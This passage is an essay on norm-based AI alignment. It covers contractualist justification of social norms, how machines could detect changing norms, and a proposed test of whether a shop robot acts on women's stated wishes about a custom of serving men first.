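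Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a good reply, because they don't want AI to follow whatever norms prevail. They accept that many social norms are oppressive, and they want systems that can reason about norms and adapt as they change. On one version of their view, a standard must be justifiable to everyone it affects, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. The custom of serving men first fails this test because women have good reason to reject it. But to reach that conclusion, a machine has to understand how the custom disadvantages women, and it can't learn this just from seeing them comply. Norm-based alignment therefore still requires machines to understand what people want.

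The machine also has to notice when a norm has changed. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots trained on examples of good behaviour, such as children's stories, may learn outdated norms and help preserve them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating rules as stored results of agreements. An agent would follow them in ordinary cases but consult the reasons behind them when circumstances change. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency is over. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that the emphasis on judgement in Anthropic's constitution for its models should, in principle, help them cope with changing norms.

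Relying on judgement also has risks, because a machine might be as confident that smoking feathers is a waste of time as it is that serving men first is unfair. Neither custom has an obvious practical benefit, so the machine can't distinguish them by usefulness alone. It has to find out how the people burdened by each custom feel about it, and asking them is a sensible start.

A version of the changed-goal check could test whether a shop robot acts on what women tell it about a custom of serving men first. In both conditions, customers expect the robot to follow the custom and complain if it doesn't. In one, the women privately tell it that they are happy to wait, and in the other, that they want everyone served in order of arrival. A robot that only follows the prevailing norm will behave the same way in both. One that gives weight to the women's wishes has a reason to serve people in order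 of arrival in the second condition, even if complaints lower its rating. If the women say they are happy to wait, that might still not settle whether the robot should follow the custom, because women who have lived with it all their lives may have learned not to want anything else.
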